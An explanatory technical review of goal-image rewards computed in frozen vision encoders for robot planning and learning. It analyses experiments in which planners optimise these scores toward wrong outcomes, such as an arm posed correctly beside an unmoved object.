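# When distance to a goal image in a frozen encoder rewards the wrong robot outcome

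## How distance to a goal image becomes a robot's reward

A goal image is a picture of a scene as it should look when a robot has finished its task, such as a kitchen with the kettle on the back burner. Engineers use goal images to tell robots what to do, instead of a written instruction or a hand-written formula that awards points for progress. The robot then needs a measure of how far the scene in front of its camera is from the goal image. Subtracting one image from the other pixel by pixel is a poor measure because a slight change of light alters almost every pixel. Engineers often instead pass both images through a large neural network already trained on photographs or video, and measure the distance between the two outputs.

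An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's embedding. It is frozen if its weights stay fixed while the robot learns or plans. The goal distance is the distance between the embeddings of the current image and the goal image. A robot that brings this distance close to zero has made the scene match the goal image, as far as the encoder can distinguish them, but it may not have completed the task. For example, if the task is to move a kettle, the arm can reach exactly the pose in the goal image without moving the kettle. That scene can have a lower goal distance than one with the kettle in the right place and the arm slightly out of position. A wrong outcome here is a state that scores better than another state that is closer to completing the task.

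Goal images are practical because the user only has to supply one picture. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* that the position of every object is available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen, and that engineers have to do a good deal of work on the reward for each new task. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal for a learning machine as an embedding paired with a function that measures progress towards it. A photograph supplies only the embedding, so the distance to that embedding has to serve as the progress function. The encoder's training determines the shape of that function, with no input from whoever set the task. The photograph also shows the table, the wall and the final pose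 of the arm, though the task may concern only the kettle.

### The two formulas

Some encoders give one vector for the whole image. Ma and colleagues use the ordinary straight-line distance between two such vectors. With φ(o) for the embedding of the current image o, and g for the goal image, the goal distance is

$$d(o) = \lVert \varphi(o) - \varphi(g) \rVert_2 .$$

Other encoders divide the image into a grid of squares, called patches, and give one vector per patch. The usual score is then the mean squared difference, in the form used by Liu and Ding (2026), in *DOCK*:

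$$c(o) = \frac{1}{NM} \sum_{u=1}^{N} \lVert E(o)_u - E(g)_u \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where E(o)ᵤ is the vector for patch u, N is the number of patches and M is the length of each vector. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, work with 256 patches of 1,280 numbers each, so the formula boils 327,680 differences down to one figure. Each patch has the same weight in it, 1/256, whether it shows the kettle or a stretch of bare wall.

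Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, add up absolute differences instead of squared ones, which changes how much a few large differences count but still weights every patch equally. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, compared the two and got better results from squares in simulated navigation and real manipulation. Their general formula also allows a second term for the robot's own joint and gripper readings, which rewards a correct arm pose directly.

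In reinforcement learning, where a robot learns by trial and error to collect reward, the reward is the negative of the goal distance. In planning, where a program searches for good actions before the robot moves, the goal distance is a cost to minimise. Because the two differ only in sign, a wrong state with a lower cost than the right one also has a higher reward. Experiments of both kinds are therefore evidence about whether the goal distance can be trusted.

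Ma and colleagues pay the reward in instalments. At each step the robot receives the fall in distance since the previous step, $r_t = d(o_t) - d(o_{t+1})$. Over T steps the instalments add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl[ d(o_t) - d(o_{t+1}) \bigr] = d(o_0) - d(o_T),$$

because every distance in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The starting distance is the same for all plans that begin from the same state. Only the last frame, then, can make one plan score better than another. A plan that lifts the kettle and puts it back earns nothing for the lift, and a plan whose last frame happens to look right gets full credit however the robot got there.

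The cancellation is exact only without discounting. Reinforcement learning usually shrinks later rewards by a factor γ per step, which leaves some weight on the frames in between. With γ = 0.98, the last frame has about 80% of the weight in a 12-step plan but only about 14% in a 100-step episode, so a robot trained with discounting also gets more reward for getting close early.

Not every planner scores only the last frame of a plan. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) adds up the cost over the whole plan, and its best model reaches 97% success in a two-room navigation task with randomly placed walls. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang object to last-frame scoring because a robot normally executes only the first part of a plan before planning again, so it never reaches the scored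 frame under that plan. In their tests, scoring the end of the executed part instead was enough to fix two standard tasks. A failure under last-frame scoring may therefore come from the choice of frame to score, even when the distance itself is sound.

### What the encoders learned to do

Eight encoders recur in the experiments. Their builders trained them on quite different tasks, few of which had anything to do with robots.

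| Encoder | Training material | Training task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs | Name the kind of object in the photograph | One vector |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions from the web | Match each picture to its caption | Usually one vector |
| R3M | Ego4D, first-person videos of people at everyday tasks | Place frames that are close in time near each other, and match clips to text descriptions | One vector |
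| VIP | Ego4D | Make the distance to a clip's last frame fall smoothly as the clip runs | One vector |
| DINOv2, DINOv3 | Very large sets of unlabelled photographs | Give matching outputs for different crops of one photograph | One vector, and one per patch |
| I-JEPA | ImageNet, without the labels | Predict the embeddings of hidden blocks of a picture from the visible part | One vector per patch |
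| V-JEPA 2 | More than a million hours of video, plus images | Predict the embeddings of hidden parts of a clip | One vector per patch |

ResNet is the name of a network design that R3M and VIP both use, but in comparisons of encoders it means a network of that design trained on ImageNet. Some experiments use a version trained without labels.

VIP is the only one of these encoders trained so that distance to an image represents progress towards a goal. Ma and colleagues, who built VIP, prove that this distance falls at every step along an optimal path if actions have fixed effects and embedding distance can exactly represent the number of remaining steps. Neither condition holds perfectly on real video. The training clips also mostly show people succeeding, so they probably contain few frames of a hand in its final pose beside an untouched object, which gave training few chances to push such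 frames away from the goal. VIP still gave a better reward than the older encoders in the simulated kitchen that Ma and colleagues used, but most of the tasks remained unsolved.

Researchers have mostly used encoders with patch outputs for planning. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) froze DINOv2 and trained a world model, a second network that predicts the next patch embeddings from the current ones and the robot's action. They argue that patches keep spatial detail that a robot needs and that a single vector for the whole image loses. Assran and colleagues trained the same kind of world model on top of V-JEPA 2, using under 62 hours of robot video, and called it V-JEPA 2-AC.

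### From score to action

Most of these experiments use a sampling planner to find actions that improve the score. It tries many action sequences and keeps the ones with the best scores. The two commonly used planners are the cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI).

CEM, as Zhou and colleagues set it out, runs like this:

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
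2. Draw N random action sequences, each T steps long, from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.
3. For each sequence, run the world model forward T steps and compute the goal distance of the last predicted embedding.
4. Keep the K sequences with the lowest distance, the elites, and fit a new Gaussian to them.
5. Draw again from the new Gaussian, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Execute the first action or the first few, take a new picture, and start again.

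The plain version of the cross-entropy method, which *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020) gives as pseudocode, restarts from a wide Gaussian around zero at each new decision. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) sample 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and keep 30 elites per round, for a total of 9,000 imagined futures per decision.

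MPPI dates from *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015), whose method runs the samples in parallel on a graphics processor. It starts from a current plan and makes K noisy copies of it. Each copy k gets a cost Jₖ from its predicted future, and then, in the notation of *Sampling at Scale* (2026), a weight

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-\alpha J_k)}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} \exp(-\alpha J_r)} .$$

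The planner adds the weighted average of the noise to the current plan. The larger α is, the more the weight concentrates on the best-scoring copies. The robot executes the first action. The planner then typically shifts the remaining plan forward by one step and uses it as the next starting point, as *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes. Terver and colleagues treat MPPI as a variant of CEM, which is reasonable because MPPI gives bad samples very little weight, while CEM discards all but the elites.

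Adding the same constant to every cost changes nothing in either CEM or MPPI, so the starting distance in the telescoping sum has no effect. Squaring the distances changes the weights in MPPI but not the elites in CEM, because CEM uses only the order of the costs. Neither method has any information about the task beyond the score, so if the reachable state with the lowest goal distance is a wrong one, a better search is more likely to find it.

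### An invented example

In a hypothetical image of 256 patches, each patch that differs from the goal image adds 1 to the sum, and the others add 0. A misplaced object changes 12 patches, six where the object is and six where the goal image shows it. An arm 5 cm from its goal pose changes 40 patches because the arm is large.

If the arm is exactly where the goal image shows it but the object has not moved, the cost is 12/256 = 0.047. If the object is in place but the arm is 5 cm off, the cost is 40/256 = 0.156. CEM would therefore rank the unfinished task above the finished one, and MPPI with α = 10 would give it about three times the weight.

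The order would reverse only if the object's patches counted more than 3.3 times as much as the arm's, or if the arm came close enough to its final pose to change fewer than 12 patches. The cost is zero when both the object and the arm match the goal image, so the finished task with the arm in place is still the best state. But reaching for the object may take the arm away from its final pose, and each such move raises the cost before the object has moved.

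The example also shows a second problem. Suppose the robot slides the object from 30 cm away to 15 cm away, and the object is small enough not to overlap its target in either position. It still changes 12 patches, so the cost stays at 0.047 even though the robot has covered half the distance. A plateau is a region like this, where the reward hardly changes, or changes without a consistent direction, as the robot makes progress.

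In practice, most patch encoders mix information across the image, so moving an object also changes the vectors of nearby patches, and some patches change far more than others. How much the arm, the object and the background each contribute to the distance needs to be measured for each encoder and scene. The object's share can be very small. Liu and Ding put it at about 3% in one set of simulated manipulation scenes.

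### Four ways for a run to fail

Four different faults can leave a robot's arm beside an object that never moved, so the score is an obvious possible cause but not the only one.

The score may rank a wrong state above a better one, as in the comparison of 0.047 with 0.156. It may also be flat, so that the planner has no direction to follow and wanders or stops. The world model may predict badly, for instance by showing the object moving with the gripper when the gripper has missed it. The score then ranks the predicted futures correctly, but the robot executes a useless plan. Or the search may be too weak to sample the good action sequence. *VIScore*, a diagnostic tool for world models, instead divides the causes by component, into encoder, predictor, planner and task tolerance. Tolerance is a useful addition because a robot that leaves the object 3 cm from its target fails a strict test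 and passes a lenient one with the same score and plan.

The faults also interact. Mylonas and Spyropoulos describe a planner that has to make a detour whose first moves increase the measured distance to the goal. A longer plan could include the later progress that makes these moves worthwhile, but longer plans are harder to search and give the world model more steps over which to accumulate error. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes a related search problem. Goal distance can have many local minima, which are states from which every small change increases the distance, and a sampling planner may get stuck in one although a better state exists.

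Liu and Ding stress that a success rate cannot show whether the world model, the score or the search is at fault. They therefore remove the world model. They save the simulator's state, execute each candidate action sequence from it, render the resulting image, and score that image against the goal. Because the simulator's dynamics are exact, only the score and the search remain as possible causes of failure. Increasing the search then helps to tell those two apart. If success rises, the search was too weak. If success falls even though the planner is finding lower goal distances, the score is ranking wrong states first. No change is harder to interpret, because success may have plateaued or the smaller search may already have found a wrong state.

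Ranking tests avoid the search as well. Liu and Ding take 360 starting states, execute 300 candidate sequences from each, and order the outcomes twice, once by goal distance and once by progress computed from the simulator's true positions. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. For n outcomes without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

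where δᵢ is the difference between outcome i's places in the two orders. Identical orders give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. Liu and Ding compute it separately for each starting state and then average, which matches the planner's situation, since a planner only ever compares futures that start from the same place.

Other groups use similar tests. Mylonas and Spyropoulos render a ball at every legal position in a maze and compare the ranking by goal distance with the ranking by true path length. Sakib and colleagues take two neighbours of a recorded state, one of them truly nearer the goal, and measure how often the nearer one has the lower goal distance; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) computes the rank correlation for a simulated arm twice, once from predicted outcomes and once from images taken after execution. The patch-by-patch costs it tested did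 worse than its own object-based cost even on the post-execution images, so bad prediction alone could not explain their failures. However, the correlation is with the gripper's distance from its goal pose, so a cost could do well without reflecting anything about the object.

Rank correlation can mislead because it averages over all the candidates, while a planner acts on the few at the top. Suppose five outcomes have true places 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the score puts them in places 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. The correlation is 0.7, which is fairly high, but the planner picks the third-best outcome. Conversely, the first choice can be correct even when the correlation is low. Liu and Ding therefore also report how often a successful candidate has a lower cost than an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is again chance. Exact dynamics has a more basic limit, because it needs a simulator that can return to a saved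 state hundreds of times. Nobody can replay the same moment on a real robot with 300 different action sequences, so when a real arm stops beside an unmoved object, it is much harder to show that the score was at fault.

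## A simulated kitchen where stronger search lowers success

In 2022 Ma and colleagues, who built the VIP encoder, found that a planner can do worse when it searches more. In a simulated kitchen, they scored action sequences only by distance to a goal image and let the planner try more sequences at each decision. Success rose with VIP but often fell with R3M and ResNet, two encoders that roboticists were already using. The study is now dated as a guide to choosing an encoder, since Sakib and colleagues and others have tested newer ones such as DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2. Its design is still useful because the simulator ran every candidate sequence, so errors in predicting the results of actions can't explain the drop in success.

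### How VIP learns a distance from video

VIP treats each stretch of video as an attempt to reach its last frame. Every frame before the last earns a reward of −1 and the last earns 0, so the total reward from any frame onwards counts the steps still to go. Training pushes the embedding distance towards that count. Each later step counts slightly less, by a factor γ = 0.98, so a frame K steps from the goal should ideally lie at a distance of

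$$1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{K-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^K}{1-\gamma} .$$

The ideal distance is 1 for the second-to-last frame, about 9.1 ten steps before the goal and 31.8 fifty steps before it, and it can never exceed 50. Even a perfectly trained VIP would therefore reward early progress less than late progress. The last step before the goal reduces the ideal distance by 1, while a step taken a hundred steps earlier reduces it by only 0.13.

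Human video contains no robot commands, and reinforcement learning normally needs to know which action led to which result. Ma and colleagues get round this by rewriting the problem in a dual form that needs only pairs of consecutive frames. With d(o) for the distance from frame o to the last frame, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[d(o_0)\bigr] + \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[\exp\bigl(1 + \gamma\, d(o') - d(o)\bigr)\bigr] ,$$

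where o₀ is the first frame of the stretch, o and o′ are consecutive frames within it, and 𝔼 is the average over the training video. (The equation printed in the article has the signs of d(o) and d(o′) the other way round, but its derivation and sample code both give this version.) The first term pulls the first frame towards the goal. The second is large when a frame is less than one full step further out than the frame after it, so it pushes earlier frames outwards.

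R3M's grouping of frames by time does not force the distance to fall evenly over a whole task. Ma and colleagues compared this grouping with VIP's objective on 100 simulated demonstrations of a robot opening a cabinet door, using two-dimensional embeddings so that they could plot them. On a demonstration not used in training, the distance to the last frame fell smoothly with VIP's objective but had many local minima with grouping by time. The test was easy because the training videos showed the same task.

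The full version of VIP learned from about 72,000 Ego4D clips, or 4.3 million frames. R3M used the same clips and network design, and Ma and colleagues also copied its training settings. Differences between VIP and R3M therefore come mostly from their training objectives, although R3M also learned from text descriptions of the clips.

VIP's formula uses straight-line distance, which is the same in both directions, so it treats getting from A to B as just as easy as getting from B to A. But a bottle that one push can knock over takes a careful grasp to stand up again. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but did not see it hurt performance in their tasks.

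### The kitchen

FrankaKitchen is a simulator in which a seven-jointed Franka arm operates kitchen objects. The study used all twelve of its tasks, each seen from a left, a centre and a right camera. It ran each encoder with three random seeds on each of these 36 combinations of task and camera, for a total of 108 runs per encoder, so a single run changes an encoder's success rate by just under one percentage point.

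Each task had an Easy and a Hard version. Easy runs began at the twentieth frame of a successful demonstration, with the hand already near the object, and lasted 50 steps. Hard runs began with the hand above the edge of the stove in every task and lasted 100 steps. In both versions, the goal image was the last frame of the same demonstration.

The goal images were about as favourable as possible, since they came from the same simulator and camera and showed the same robot. Ma and colleagues list as a limitation that they tested VIP only with goals from the robot's own surroundings. A user's phone photograph of a tidy kitchen would be a harder goal.

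They also warn that the twentieth frame is a crude starting point, which makes some tasks much easier and leaves others hard, and that some tasks are harder from certain cameras, so they draw conclusions only from the totals. Because the 108 runs repeat the same twelve tasks, those totals are weaker evidence than 108 independent runs would provide.

The planner was MPPI with its default settings of 12-step plans and 32 candidate sequences per decision. The five encoders in the main comparison were VIP, R3M, CLIP and two ResNets trained on ImageNet, one with labels and one without (by a method called MoCo). All five used the same size of network, ResNet50.

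### More candidates

With 32 candidates, VIP solved about 30% of the tasks, more than any other encoder, and it was the only one to make real progress on the Hard versions. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of candidates, VIP improved steadily to 44%, but R3M and ResNet often did worse. They call this reward hacking, which means collecting reward without doing the task.

They suggest that the older encoders' rewards are full of local minima unrelated to progress, and that a stronger optimiser exploits them. The planner looks only 12 steps ahead in a run of 50 or 100, so even a strong search, which would usually escape a local minimum, can get stuck in one. If every way of finishing the task first raises the distance for longer than 12 steps, the best-scoring plan is to stay put, and a planner that tries more candidates is more likely to find that plan. A smaller search is more erratic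 and may sometimes escape by chance.

*Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) proves that such traps can exist even with perfect predictions. Its example places the robot's states on the curve (s, s²) with the goal at s = 2, so the squared distance to the goal is (s − 2)² + (s² − 4)². This distance is 18 at s = −1 and rises to about 20.6 near s = −0.3 before falling to zero at the goal. A robot at s = −1 that can plan only a short way along the curve scores best by not moving. It makes the same choice at every later decision, so it never reaches the goal, even though the goal has the best score of all states.

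A stronger search can also go wrong by finding states that the score overrates. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, treat a planner's cost as the true cost plus an error. If N candidates are about equally good and their errors are independent and bell-shaped with spread σ, the winner looks better than it is by roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N} .$$

That is 2.6σ with 32 candidates and 4.3σ with 9,000. Their errors come from a world model's predictions, but the same arithmetic applies to errors in the encoder's distance.

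Errors of this kind do not make success fall on their own. If they are independent of a candidate's true quality, extra candidates bring smaller and smaller gains but do not make the average choice worse. Success falls only if the score greatly overrates certain bad states that are rare enough for a small search to miss. A success rate that falls as the search grows is therefore stronger evidence against the score than a success rate that is low, provided the fall is larger than the variation between seeds.

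Stronger search helped one of the weak encoders, a masked autoencoder (MAE) trained on Ego4D. An MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. It did better with more candidates but stayed far below VIP. MoCo still gave a poor reward when trained on Ego4D's human video, so that data alone does not explain VIP's advantage.

A more informative comparison kept VIP's data and network and changed only the objective. The simpler version, LSTD, made each frame's distance consistent with the next frame's but left out the term that pulls the first and last frames together. It beat all the older encoders on the Easy tasks but was much less effective than VIP on the Hard ones. This supports the VIP paper's argument that a reward for long tasks has to connect the beginning of a task to its end.

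### What happened to the arm

After every step, Ma and colleagues also recorded how far the robot and the object were from their poses in the goal image. VIP reduced both errors across a wide range of tasks and cameras. With several of the older encoders, the robot's pose error increased on average.

Here the planner moved the arm away from the pose in the goal image, even though the arm took up a good part of that image. If the arm had instead reached its goal pose without touching the object, the robot's pose error would have fallen and only the object's would have stayed high. The errors are averages over twelve tasks, so in some tasks the arm may still have settled into the right pose and left the object alone.

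The pose errors make exploitation plausible but don't prove it. Proof would require showing that the larger searches ended at lower goal distances in the runs that failed. Ma and colleagues instead infer exploitation from the falling success and the pose errors. They were also comparing their own encoder, VIP, with its rivals, although they kept the planner's default settings and did not tune VIP to the tasks.

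### Comparing the reward with known progress

FrankaKitchen comes with a hand-made reward that uses the simulator's exact positions. Ma and colleagues plotted it against the embedding reward for every step the planner took on the Easy tasks. For VIP, the two correlated highly from at least one camera on 8 of the 12 tasks, with R² as high as 0.95, and from no camera on the other four. The plots also showed local minima where the two rewards disagreed, for both VIP and R3M, though they were much worse for R3M. These minima are the study's most direct evidence that a planner could gain embedding reward without making progress.

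The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, for two reasons. The hand-made reward includes the robot's pose error and a bonus for approaching the object, so an embedding that tracks only the arm could still correlate well with it. Each encoder was also judged on the runs its own reward produced, and VIP's runs contained more successes. They therefore covered a wider range of progress, which tends to raise a correlation.

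Another check used 50-frame recordings of demonstrations on a real robot and counted the steps on which the distance to the last frame went up. Since the robot was completing the task, a good distance should mostly fall. The table also gives each encoder's average success in imitation learning, where a robot copies demonstrated actions and uses the encoder only for perception.

| Encoder | Share of backward steps | Imitation success (%) |
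|---|---|---|
| VIP | 0.243 | 53.6 |
| R3M | 0.323 | 55.9 |
| ResNet50 | 0.366 | 41.8 |
| MoCo | 0.380 | 45.0 |
| CLIP | 0.438 | 44.3 |

In a 50-frame demonstration, which has 49 steps, VIP penalised the robot on about 12 steps and CLIP on about 21. Many of these reversals may be tiny, because the camera took 25 frames a second and little changes from one frame to the next. But VIP also had far fewer large jumps in reward, up or down, than R3M.

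For a good reward, the distance to the goal image must fall smoothly along a demonstration, but checking this leaves out the states that matter most for a planner. Demonstrations contain few failures, while a planner searches everywhere it can reach. Even if the distance never rises during a demonstration, it could still be very low at a useless pose that no demonstrator visited.

The imitation results show that an embedding can contain useful information even when distances between embeddings make a poor reward. R3M was slightly better than VIP for imitation but much worse as a reward, so picking the encoder with the best imitation score in this table would have given the wrong one for a reward. A network trained on demonstrations can learn to use whichever parts of an embedding reveal the object's position. The distance formula weights all the numbers equally, so larger differences that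 are irrelevant to the task can outweigh the useful ones.

### Learning from the reward

In another kitchen test, the robot learned by trial and error using natural policy gradient, with half a million steps on Easy tasks and a million on Hard ones. VIP reached 40% success, again well ahead of the other encoders. This figure is the highest success rate so far in training, measured every 10,000 steps, so it somewhat overstates every encoder's performance.

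Each encoder now supplied both the reward and the robot's view of the scene, so VIP's lead could have come from either. Ma and colleagues therefore kept VIP's view but replaced its distance with a reward given only on completion. The robot then solved no tasks, and it made no progress with exact positions from the simulator either. VIP's distance clearly helped the robot learn in a way that a completion reward could not. Noh (2023), in *An Investigation into Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, later got faster learning by combining VIP's reward with a completion reward and expert demonstrations.

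The real-robot experiments did not involve trial and error. For each of four tasks, Ma and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations, or 10 demonstrations and 20 failures for the drawer, and trained a controller to copy the recorded actions. Plain imitation gives every action the same weight. Reward-weighted imitation multiplies each action's weight by

$$\exp(\tau\, r_t) ,$$

where rₜ is the fall in goal distance at that step and τ sets how strongly the reward counts. The controller then copies the actions that brought the image closer to the goal more faithfully than the rest. In place of one goal image, the reward used the average embedding of the last frames of all the task's demonstrations.

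Each figure below is the success rate in ten trials, so ten percentage points are a single trial.

| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, plain | R3M, weighted | R3M, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Push a bottle to a line | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

VIP's weighting raised the number of successes on every task, by between four and seven out of ten trials. R3M's weighting helped on the drawer and the bottle, but the robot never succeeded with it on the melon or the towel. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that only VIP's reward is informative enough for the harder tasks.

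But plain imitation, which uses no reward, also scored zero on the melon and the towel with R3M. R3M's features may have captured too little of these scenes for a controller to learn from 20 demonstrations. If so, even a perfect reward could have left the result at zero. Separating the effect of the features from that of the reward would require training with VIP's features and R3M's weights, and with R3M's features and VIP's weights. On the drawer, where R3M had room to improve, its weighting added seven successes and VIP's added five, although VIP could not go above ten.

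The weighting may also have been stronger for one encoder than for the other. Both used the same τ on each task, 0.1 on all but the drawer. The same τ produces a stronger weighting when an embedding's distances cover a larger range, and the ranges for VIP and R3M may differ. Ma and colleagues rescale the two sets of distances when they plot them together. They also note that plain imitation with R3M did better in its developers' robot tests, which used other tasks and a separate camera angle for each.

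The robot results are weak evidence about wrong outcomes. A controller that copies demonstrations does not search for states with a low goal distance, so it has few opportunities to exploit a misleadingly low one. In the failed melon trials, the VIP controller still grasped the melon. The other controllers often pushed it against the outside of the plate, but this may just have been poor copying.

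### Heavier search with newer encoders

More search usually helps when the starting search is weak. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, two world models built on frozen DINOv2. In one task, Push-T, a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a given pose. Raising the number of samples per plan from 320 to 9,000 lifted JEPA-WM's success on this task from 12.5% to 67.4% when the pusher followed a single plan without corrections. Success rose in all six combinations of model and task tested.

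Success rose even though the score ranked the final candidates poorly. When Zhang and Li executed the Push-T candidates and scored the real images instead of the predicted ones, the loss from choosing by the score fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, on a scale where 0 is the best available choice and 1 is a random one. The distance could guide the search into a promising region but was too coarse to pick the best plan within it. The kitchen planner's search was very small by comparison, with 32 candidates per decision, which may be part of why VIP had so much to gain from a larger one.

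Jia and colleagues quadrupled an already large search, using the same two kinds of world model. On Push-T, DINO-WM went from 62 to 70 successes out of 96, and JEPA-WM from 68 to 70. On 112 short tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, DINO-WM fell from 45 to 43 while JEPA-WM rose from 27 to 34. The larger search found a lower predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks, but this brought few additional successes.

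On Meta-World, prediction errors were a bigger problem than the encoder's distance. Jia and colleagues measured how often DINO-WM's planning objective ranked a successful plan above a failed one. It did so 94% of the time when they scored the images the robot actually reached, but only 54%, close to chance, when they scored the world model's predictions. A heavier search over learned predictions can therefore fail to improve results even if the distance is sound.

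However, the 94% does not show that the distance tracks objects well. A full success required both the hand and the object to be within 5 cm of their goals. In 35 of DINO-WM's 67 failures, only the hand missed its goal, so a distance that tracks the hand closely would do well on this test.

*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) reports a clear drop in success with more optimisation, but on very little evidence. The experiment replayed the first ten commands of Push-T runs, then gave one planning decision 4, 8 or 12 rounds of improvement and kept everything afterwards the same. Success fell from 9 to 8 to 7 out of 16 runs. In both lost runs, the extra rounds had found a plan with a much lower goal distance (10.3 instead of 19.7 in one, and 7.5 instead of 21.7 in the other). The kitchen study lacks this comparison of scores. However, both losses came from the same scene out of eight, and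 the encoder was trained together with its world model instead of being pretrained separately. The futures were also predicted, so Chen cannot say whether the distance or the predictions caused the losses.

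## Tabletop tasks where the arm's pose outweighs the object

In the simulated kitchen, several of the older encoders led the planner to move the arm away from its pose in the goal image. Sakib and colleagues reported a different fault in November 2026. They found that in Meta-World's tabletop tasks, goal distance rewards a correct arm pose so strongly that the object's position hardly matters. They first measured this without a planner, on images of scenes they arranged themselves, and then tried several repairs. The repairs are useful as evidence because they change different parts of the system.

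### A small hand error against an unfinished task

The planner under test was a JEPA-WM that Terver and colleagues had released, which compares images by their 256 DINOv2 patches. Sakib and colleagues arranged 30 scenes in each of eleven Meta-World tasks. They placed the object and the arm independently, using inverse kinematics (a calculation of the joint angles that bring the hand to a chosen point). They could then compute what they call an exchange rate. With D for the goal distance, it is

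$$R = \frac{D(\text{hand 5 cm off, object on target})}{D(\text{hand in place, object off target})} .$$

The denominator covers the case where the object is off target by the task's success threshold, the error at which Meta-World stops counting the task as done. If R is above 1, a finished task with the hand 5 cm out of place scores worse than an unfinished task with the hand in place. This ranking is wrong, and the test involves no search or prediction that could have caused it.

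On the nine of eleven tasks that involve an object, the median R for the released planner ranged from 2.6 to 14. Raw pixels, with no encoder, gave 6.3 to 35. DINOv2, V-JEPA 2 and SigLIP (an encoder trained on captioned pictures, like CLIP) gave roughly 2 to 14. CLIP was neutral on the plate-sliding task, with a ratio of 1.0, but gave 1.9 to 16 on the other eight. Since raw pixels have the strongest bias, the bias comes from the image itself, where the arm is large and the object small, and the encoders only partly reduce it.

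Sakib and colleagues also measured how much different parts of the image contribute to the distance between real start and goal images. Robot patches fill about half the image but account for 72 to 79% of the squared distance, so an average robot patch contributes about 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as an average patch elsewhere. The object, the table and the background together account for the remaining 21 to 28%.

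The encoder registers the object's position. A linear readout, a weighted sum of the features fitted to predict position, located the object with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the success threshold. That is precise enough to tell a finished task from an unfinished one, but the distance formula gives this information too little weight.

### How much depends on the 5 cm

Sakib and colleagues report the ratio only for a hand shift of 5 cm. This choice has a precedent in *Meta-World* (2019), which uses 5 cm as the tolerance for the hand in its reaching tasks. But a smaller shift would have given smaller ratios, by an amount that depends on how the encoder distance grows as the hand moves.

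If the embedding changes in proportion to the movement, the squared distance grows with the square of the shift. A 2 cm shift would then reduce the ratios from 2.6–14 to 0.4–2.2, and the bias would disappear on some tasks. If the squared distance instead grows in proportion to the shift, as it may when a moving arm changes more and more patches, the ratios would be 1.0–5.6. Repeating the test at 1, 2 and 10 cm would show which relationship fits better.

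*Meta-World*'s success thresholds also vary by task: 2 cm for pressing a button, 3 cm for opening a drawer, 5 cm for pushing an object or opening a window, and 7 cm for sliding a plate or opening a faucet. The button task thus compares a 5 cm hand error with a 2 cm object error, which inflates its ratio. The ratio for sliding a plate is too low because the plate moves 7 cm and the hand only 5 cm. If both moved 7 cm, CLIP's neutral 1.0 on that task would rise to between 1.4 and 2.0 under the same two assumptions.

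R probably overstates how strongly the score favours leaving the object alone. An object at its success threshold is nearly in place, while an untouched object is usually further from its target and may add more to the distance. The overstatement is limited because the distance levels off once a small object no longer overlaps its target. The share of 72 to 79% avoids this problem because it covers the whole change from start to goal, but it depends on how far the arm travels in each task.

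These choices affect how large the bias is more than whether it exists. The hand's exact position doesn't matter for success in tasks such as opening a drawer or sliding a plate, so any weight the distance gives it can mislead a planner. Finding out whether the bias is large enough to make a robot fail requires closed-loop tests, in which the robot acts, takes a new picture and plans again.

### No object task solved with exact dynamics

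Sakib and colleagues ran six object tasks: pressing a button, pushing an object to a target, opening a drawer, sliding a plate, opening a faucet and opening a window. They planned with CEM, using 300 candidates, 10 elites and 15 rounds, and used exact dynamics to rule out prediction errors. Each task had 12 episodes of 100 steps.

The planner solved none of the 72 episodes, but it did well on two control tasks. It closed a drawer in 100% of episodes and succeeded in 96% on reach-wall, where the hand only has to reach a point near a wall. (Twelve episodes cannot give 96%, so this figure probably includes extra runs.) The search and the simulator therefore worked, at least when the task depended only on the arm's pose. Closing a drawer is probably easy because the hand's final pose lies where the open drawer was, so moving the hand there also pushes the drawer shut.

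Zhang and Li also tested this family of planners on Meta-World, but they used the reach-wall task, which the robot can complete without touching an object. A Meta-World success rate therefore doesn't necessarily show that a planner can manipulate objects.

A success rate of zero does not show where the arm stopped or rule out that the goal was simply too far away. Jia and colleagues note that the official Meta-World test puts the goal 100 steps ahead, while a plan covers only about 30. No plan can finish the task, so the planner has to rank unfinished plans by their scores. They examined 44 such failures using learned predictions, and an expert's first 30 actions never scored better than the planner's own candidates. An expert may well spend those 30 actions reaching for a handle, which can take the hand away from its final pose.

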